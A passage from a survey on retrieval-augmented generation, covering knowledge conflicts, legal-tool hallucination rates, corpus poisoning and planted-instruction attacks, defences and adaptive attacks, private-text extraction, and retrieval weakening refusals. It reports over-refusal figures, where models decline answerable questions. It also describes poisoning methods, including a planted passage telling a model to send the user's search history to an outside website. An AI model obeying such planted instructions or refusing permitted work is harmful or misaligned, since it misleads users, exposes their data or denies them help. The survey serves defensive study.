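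Larger and newer models were no better at indicating that they lacked an answer. The larger ones answered more questions correctly, so high accuracy is a poor predictor of how a model behaves when the evidence is missing. The prompt included no warning that the game might contain items newer than the models' information. Adding one might reduce false claims that an item doesn't exist.

Training a model to abstain more can also make it decline questions it should answer. One 3-billion-weight model trained this way abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that training, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) shows a similar tradeoff in general-purpose models. Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction between passages in that test but declined 25.9% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

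### When the document and the model's memory disagree

In a knowledge conflict, the retrieved text supports one answer and the model's weights another. Current models mostly follow the text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false statement before each of 450 questions, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Llama 4 Maverick, the most resistant of the five models, did so about 85% of the time.

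Many of the facts were obscure, and the models got only 40–62% of the questions right on their own, so accepting the statement was often reasonable. But they also gave up correct answers. In a version of the test that restated GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model still switched to the false one on 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

The instructions in the prompt made the largest difference. When the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and asked the models to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false statement only 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time. Testing with a single unsourced sentence is artificial, because a model may take the sentence as something the user wants it to assume.

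In 2021 the main worry was the reverse. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the method of substituting a false answer into a real document. They took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked whom the US fought in World War I. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. Their measure was the memorization ratio:

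memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

For a T5 model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. The model was therefore mostly repeating answers from its question-answering training. For answers that had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. Adding passages with substituted answers to the training data cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% and raised accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%.

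Current models usually haven't been trained on the test's own question set, which probably explains part of the reversal. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the substitutions sometimes made a passage ungrammatical or confusing, and T5 often gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute.

### Should a model trust its documents?

A model that always follows its documents can take in any update, but it also repeats any error in them. Relying only on memory would avoid those errors but miss the updates, so a model does best if it can tell good documents from bad ones. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how well models do this. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and sports records, and altered the answers in the source documents by varying amounts.

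| Model | Followed the document when only the document was right | Followed it when only the model's memory was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 52.9% |

All six models tested accepted correct documents fairly readily, but they differed more in how often they rejected false ones. They rejected wildly wrong values more often than slightly wrong ones. For example, GPT-4o accepted a document that gave a drug's maximum daily dose as 45 mg instead of the correct 30 mg, but not one that gave it as 300 mg. Models also followed the document more when they had been less confident in their own answer. This is sensible, but it offers little protection against a plausible error on an unfamiliar subject, whether accidental or planted.

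These figures show when resistance is worthwhile. Suppose that the document is right in a share r of the cases where exactly one of the two sources is right. A model that always follows the document is correct in a share r of them. Claude Opus used the right answer from memory in 58.5% of cases where only its memory was right, so its accuracy is

0.901 · r + 0.585 · (1 − r)

At r = 0.5, Opus scores 74% and always following scores 50%. At r = 0.9, Opus scores 87% and always following scores 90%. The two are equal at about r = 0.86. So for a well-maintained store, always following can score higher than a model with fairly good judgment, while on the open web judgment matters more. The calculation counts all errors equally, which would be a mistake for drug doses.

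*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents persuaded models least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. These include the facts for which people most need a current document. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect from how often people edited an entry in the Wikidata database, but that test used mostly stable facts about films and books.

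### What a citation proves

A cited page can support a claim without having caused the model to make it. For example, a model might write a correct date from memory and then cite a retrieved page that gives the same date. A reader can open the page to check that it supports the claim, but finding out whether it caused the answer requires removing or altering the page and running the model again, as Longpre and colleagues did with their substitutions.

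The documents a model cites often don't support its answer. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) evaluated answers to scientific questions and gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.417 out of 1 for how faithful its answers were to the documents it cited. The same answers scored 0.756 for relevance, the highest in the comparison, and GPT-5.5 generally led the competition's official rankings. A system can therefore rank highly even when its citations don't support its answers. The paper concludes that the model answered mainly from memory when the retrieved text was noisy. This is plausible, but a low faithfulness score shows only that the cited text didn't support the claims, not where the claims came from. An automated judge produced the scores, so they may also contain errors.

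### Error rates in legal research tools

Lawyers need both correct answers and accurate citations. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, a version of a Stanford study, quotes legal publishers' claims that retrieval "eliminates" or avoids invented answers, and one company's guarantee of "hallucination-free" citations. The researchers tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance, put the questions to three commercial tools and GPT-4, and checked the answers by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

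| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | about 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 25% | at least 17% | over 60% |

(The incomplete shares for the first two tools and the accurate share for the third are 100% minus the other published figures.) An incomplete answer was a refusal or one without proper sources. Of the remaining answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinations, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and more than 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's. Ask Practical Law AI had looked fairly safe only because so many of its answers were incomplete.

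All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, so retrieval did help. The researchers wrote the questions partly to expose weaknesses, so the tools' hallucination rates may be higher than in everyday use. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) explains that the first version of the study left out the Westlaw tool, and that Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, granted access after that version appeared. The article attributes Westlaw's high rate partly to its longer answers.

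The products have changed since then. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study predates Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters had experienced attorneys review CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks. Alexander works for the company and the tasks come from its own benchmark, so this is no substitute for an independent test.

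In a newer independent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built their own systems by combining two retrievers with four language models. They asked 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and 168 about a national civil code in French. The table gives the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence didn't support.

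| Language model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, dense retrieval | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

(Das and colleagues also report a stricter measure that counts only contradicted claims. For several systems it is higher than the broader measure, which would be impossible if both used the same evidence.)

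BM25 gave fewer unsupported answers than dense retrieval with GPT-5, but more with GPT-4. The choice of retriever therefore affects both whether the evidence is found and how well the model uses it, so a developer has to test the retriever and model together.

Long answers also help explain why strong models still make such errors. With BM25 retrieval, GPT-5 made an average of 17.9 claims per answer about the GDPR, and only 1.5% of them were unsupported. If errors occurred independently, about 24% of answers of that length would contain at least one, close to the 20.1% that Das and colleagues measured. At the same error rate, only 3% of answers with two claims would contain one. In a separate set of 142 questions written by legal experts, those built on a false legal assumption caused particular trouble because the system had to reject the assumption before answering.

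## What can go wrong when others can write to or query the store?

Anyone who can add text to an external store, whether a legitimate editor or an attacker, can change a model's answers without retraining it. An attacker can edit Wikipedia articles or put up a web page, and an employee can add a false document to a company's files. People who can only ask the model questions may still be able to extract private text from the store. Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusals even when nobody has tampered with the store.

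### How much planted text does an attack need?

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that planted text must meet. The search has to retrieve it, and the model has to follow it:

P(attack succeeds) ≈ P(retrieved) · P(followed | retrieved)

Planted texts rarely succeed unless the search finds them and they support the false answer. On Natural Questions, texts that the search nearly always found but that didn't support the false answer succeeded 3% of the time. Texts designed only to steer the model succeeded 2% of the time, and the search never found them.

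For each of 100 questions, Zou and colleagues chose a false answer and added five texts to a store of 2.7 million, about 0.0002% of the total. They had no access to the store's contents, the retriever or the model. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. It did so for 99% of the questions on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, whose store held 8.8 million texts.

The system read only five passages per question, and nearly all five were planted, so the model rarely received a true one. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a weaker attack, with one planted passage per question. The false answer appeared in 60 of Llama 3 8B's 100 answers to HotpotQA questions, compared with 17 when the store was clean. With five planted passages, it appeared in 96. For a model with 70 billion weights, the counts were 57 with one planted passage and 95 with five.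 These counts include answers that mention the false claim only to reject it. When one passage was planted, a second model used as a judge classified 35 of Llama 3 8B's 100 answers as endorsing the false one.

Attacks are much harder when the store holds many passages that give the right answer. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini. For most questions, the retriever had found only one correct passage. After the researchers added more correct texts to the store, the success rate fell to 11%, and after a larger addition to 3%. The rate fell less sharply for CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that needs only one text per question. It went from 88% to 50% and then 20%. Obscure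 subjects, on which a store may have a single page, are therefore the easiest to attack.

Having the model read more passages helps only if the extra ones are good. *UniC-RAG* (2025) describes planted texts that each target many questions. They still succeeded more than 95% of the time on HotpotQA when the model read up to 50 passages, and rewording the questions before searching didn't stop them.

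### False facts and planted instructions

Planted text can state a false fact or give the model an instruction. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that tells the model to send the user's search history to an outside website. An attacker can also plant text that leads the system to refuse questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one such attack made GPT-4o mini refuse 87% of the targeted questions.

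Zou and colleagues argue that instructions are easier to detect than false facts, since reference texts rarely contain orders. A false fact looks like any other sentence, and a program can recognise it only by checking it against a more reliable source. Neither kind is always more effective. In Zou and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, instructions succeeded 62% of the time and false facts 97%, but in the later benchmark instructions succeeded 94% of the time and false facts 62%.

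False text can do harm even if nobody planted it to deceive a model. Xiang and colleagues cite Google's AI Overviews, where unreliable web content led to a suggestion to put glue on pizza.

### Filtering and its costs

Zhang and colleagues compared defences on Natural Questions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column gives the share of correct answers under an attack that had no effect on the undefended system, so it shows roughly how much each defence reduces accuracy when no attack is effective.

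| Defence | False facts | Planted instructions | CorruptRAG | Correct answers when the attack has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% | 99% |
| Removing text that a language model finds improbable | 60% | 94% | 89% | 96% |
| Asking the model to reason about which passages to trust | 57% | 41% | 62% | 98% |
| RobustRAG, separate answers | 31% | 28% | 26% | 84% |
| TrustRAG, filtering and a check against the model's own knowledge | 5% | 3% | 4% | 82% |

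The filter in the second row fails because the planted texts, written by language models, read naturally. TrustRAG stops nearly everything in this test but loses 17 points in the last column. It also lets the model's own knowledge influence the answer, which could be a drawback when the store is meant to correct outdated knowledge.

The way researchers count successful attacks can change the ranking of defences. When Dahal and Xiong looked for the false answer anywhere in the output, TrustRAG seemed to give no net protection against one planted passage on HotpotQA. It removed the false answer from 20 outputs and introduced it into 20 others. They then read all 40 pairs of answers and found that 16 of the removals were real, but only six of the introductions were. The other 14 answers mentioned the false claim but questioned or rejected it. According to a judge model, TrustRAG cut the number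 of answers endorsing the false claim from 35 to 11. It remained unclear whether TrustRAG also spoils good answers, because the judge model gave no clear verdict on whether 147 of its 200 answers to ordinary questions were correct.

A warning in the prompt can make a model more likely to endorse a false answer. When Dahal and Xiong told Llama 3 8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence, its endorsements of the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. A similar warning had made GPT-5.5 ignore most false statements in Jeripity Venkata's test, so the effect of a warning seems to depend heavily on the model.

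Detectors that look for unusual retrieval scores have a different weakness. They look for passages that stand out from the rest, so they can miss an attack in which all the passages are planted. With one planted passage, two of these detectors caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA outputs that contained the false answer, at a setting meant to give false alarms on 1% of clean questions. When all five passages were planted, they caught none of 96.

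Some filters work even when a large share of the passages are planted. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports that its filter cut the attack success rate from 99% to 18% on Natural Questions when planted passages outnumbered genuine ones ten to one. The defences in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) act on the search itself, and reduced attack success from as much as 90% to a few per cent without harming ordinary retrieval.

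### Attackers who know the defence

A defence may stop existing attacks and still fail against an attacker who has studied it. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built a system with three layers and then attacked it themselves. The first layer screens documents when they enter the store. The second re-ranks retrieved passages by trust, based partly on where they came from. The third has three language models from different companies answer the question and vote.

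The defence cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. Mohanty and colleagues then changed the format of the planted documents but kept their false claims, and all 500 they tested passed the first layer of the defence. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence.

The later layers failed together because they relied on the same retrieved passages. The three models came from different companies but all read the same false text. Their agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 in a test where almost every attack succeeded, so a unanimous vote was not evidence of a correct answer. Provenance helps only if attackers can't write to the trusted sources. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

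Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG avoids this shared failure by splitting the retrieved passages into groups and having the model answer from each group separately. It then counts the keywords in the answers and writes a final answer from those that occur often enough. Suppose it retrieves ten genuine passages about the world's highest mountain, treats each as its own group, and gets "Everest" from seven of them. If an attacker plants a passage that says "Fuji" and it displaces one of those seven, the count is still six to one, because the planted passage can't affect the answers from the other nine, whatever it says.

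This limit makes it possible to calculate the worst case. On the question set RealtimeQA, Xiang and colleagues proved that RobustRAG's answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, even if the attacker knew the defence, the model and the question. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. They mainly evaluated the case of one planted passage among ten.

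The guarantee requires that useful passages outnumber planted ones. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, nearly all the retrieved passages were planted, which explains why 31% of the false-fact attacks still succeeded against RobustRAG. Answering separately from each group of passages also works badly for questions that require combining facts from different groups. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, an adapted version cut endorsements from 42 to 20 on Natural Questions but brought no clear improvement on HotpotQA, where most questions need two articles. The method also requires running the model once for every group.

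Other defences have withstood attacks designed against them. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* reports that its filter resisted attackers who reworded their texts to look less alike. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), which removes passages that contradict the others, tested an attack aimed at its contradiction check. The attack evaded the check more easily but did less harm, even to an undefended system. The defenders devised both attacks, and someone else might find a better one. RobustRAG's proof doesn't have this weakness, but it covers only some questions and a small number of planted passages.

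The most direct protection is to control who can write to the store. A company can do this for its own manuals, and can delete a planted document once someone finds it, but nobody can control who writes to the open web.

### Drawing private text out of a store

A model can reveal its store's contents through its answers. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* with kNN-LM, whose neighbours' next words come straight from the stored text. They used about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron as the private data. They compared the original GPT-2 with a version further trained on the emails, each with and without the emails in the store.

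The attacker could only ask the system to continue or score a text. Huang and colleagues collected many continuations and kept those most likely to be copied from the emails. They then counted how many phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses matched real ones, and how many longer passages closely resembled a real email.

| Network | Emails in the store | Perplexity on emails | Identifiers recovered | Passages recovered |
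|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | No | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on emails | No | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| As released | Yes | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Trained on emails | Yes | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a private store leaks more than private training. Their figures support this for identifiers, where the store leaked 35 and training leaked 28, but not for longer passages, where the store leaked 591 and training leaked 620. Using both gave the best predictions and the most leakage. Giving the neighbours a larger share of the prediction also improved perplexity and increased leakage. Using more neighbours improved perplexity too, but it reduced leakage because each stored email then had less influence.

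Identifiers are easy to protect because a program can find them by their form. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random public ones in both the store and the training text, the attack recovered none, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. Perplexity was slightly lower, at 16.24, and the attack again recovered no identifiers when they removed the identifiers from the store and used two networks. One network, trained on the original emails, computed the store's keys, and the other, trained on cleaned emails, processed the user's text.

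Other private information, such as a remark about someone's health, has no fixed format for a program to search for. If the network had been trained on emails, replacing the emails in the store with Wikipedia text still left 561 passages recoverable. The replacement also raised perplexity to 21.46, which is worse than using no store.

Systems that put whole passages in the prompt face the same kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues list questions designed to extract confidential text as one of three main threats to retrieval systems. Huang and colleagues' counts don't apply to these systems, because a model given a passage can repeat all of it, while kNN-LM retrieves one token at a time.

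If users are allowed to see different documents, the system can check permissions before it searches and search only the documents that user may read. This is safer than retrieving a confidential passage and telling the model to keep it secret, because the model can't repeat a passage it never received. The check can't help in the case Huang and colleagues studied, in which a company uses private text to improve a service for the public. The company then has to remove the private details from the text or leave the text out of the store.

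### Do harmless documents make a model less safe?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly without retrieved documents in the prompt. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. Eight models changed markedly, most of them becoming less safe.

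Harmful paragraphs explain only part of this. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, according to two automated judges, yet Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time with these sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unsafe rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. In some cases the model misused harmless material. For example, it used a document on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases it added harmful details from its own weights, although it was instructed to use only the documents.

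Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled the documents more closely. They gave five open models no documents, documents containing the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random documents. All five models were least safe with documents containing the answer and safest with random ones, so a longer prompt isn't enough to weaken refusals. With on-topic documents that lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers no more often than usual, Phi-4 did so slightly more often, and Qwen 2.5 7B clearly more often. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only when both judges agreed, so some of their "safe" sets may have contained useful details, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

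Web pages have a stronger effect. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that even relevant pages arguing against a harmful act raised models' compliance by 25% on average, compared with no retrieval. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports lower safety scores with retrieval for Gemma models from 1 to 27 billion weights, so larger models are affected too.

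Removing relevant pages would also remove the benefit of retrieval. Nawal and colleagues instead had the model fetch the page in one step and receive the request in the next. This lowered average harmfulness from 2.66 to 2.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, without making the model less useful on harmless questions. Even with filters on requests and answers, compliance was higher than without retrieval. Choosing a safer model helps, since An and colleagues found that models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same with retrieval. But of the five models Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested, Qwen 2.5 7B was the third safest without documents and the least safe with relevant ones. Developers therefore need to test a model's refusals with retrieval switched on.
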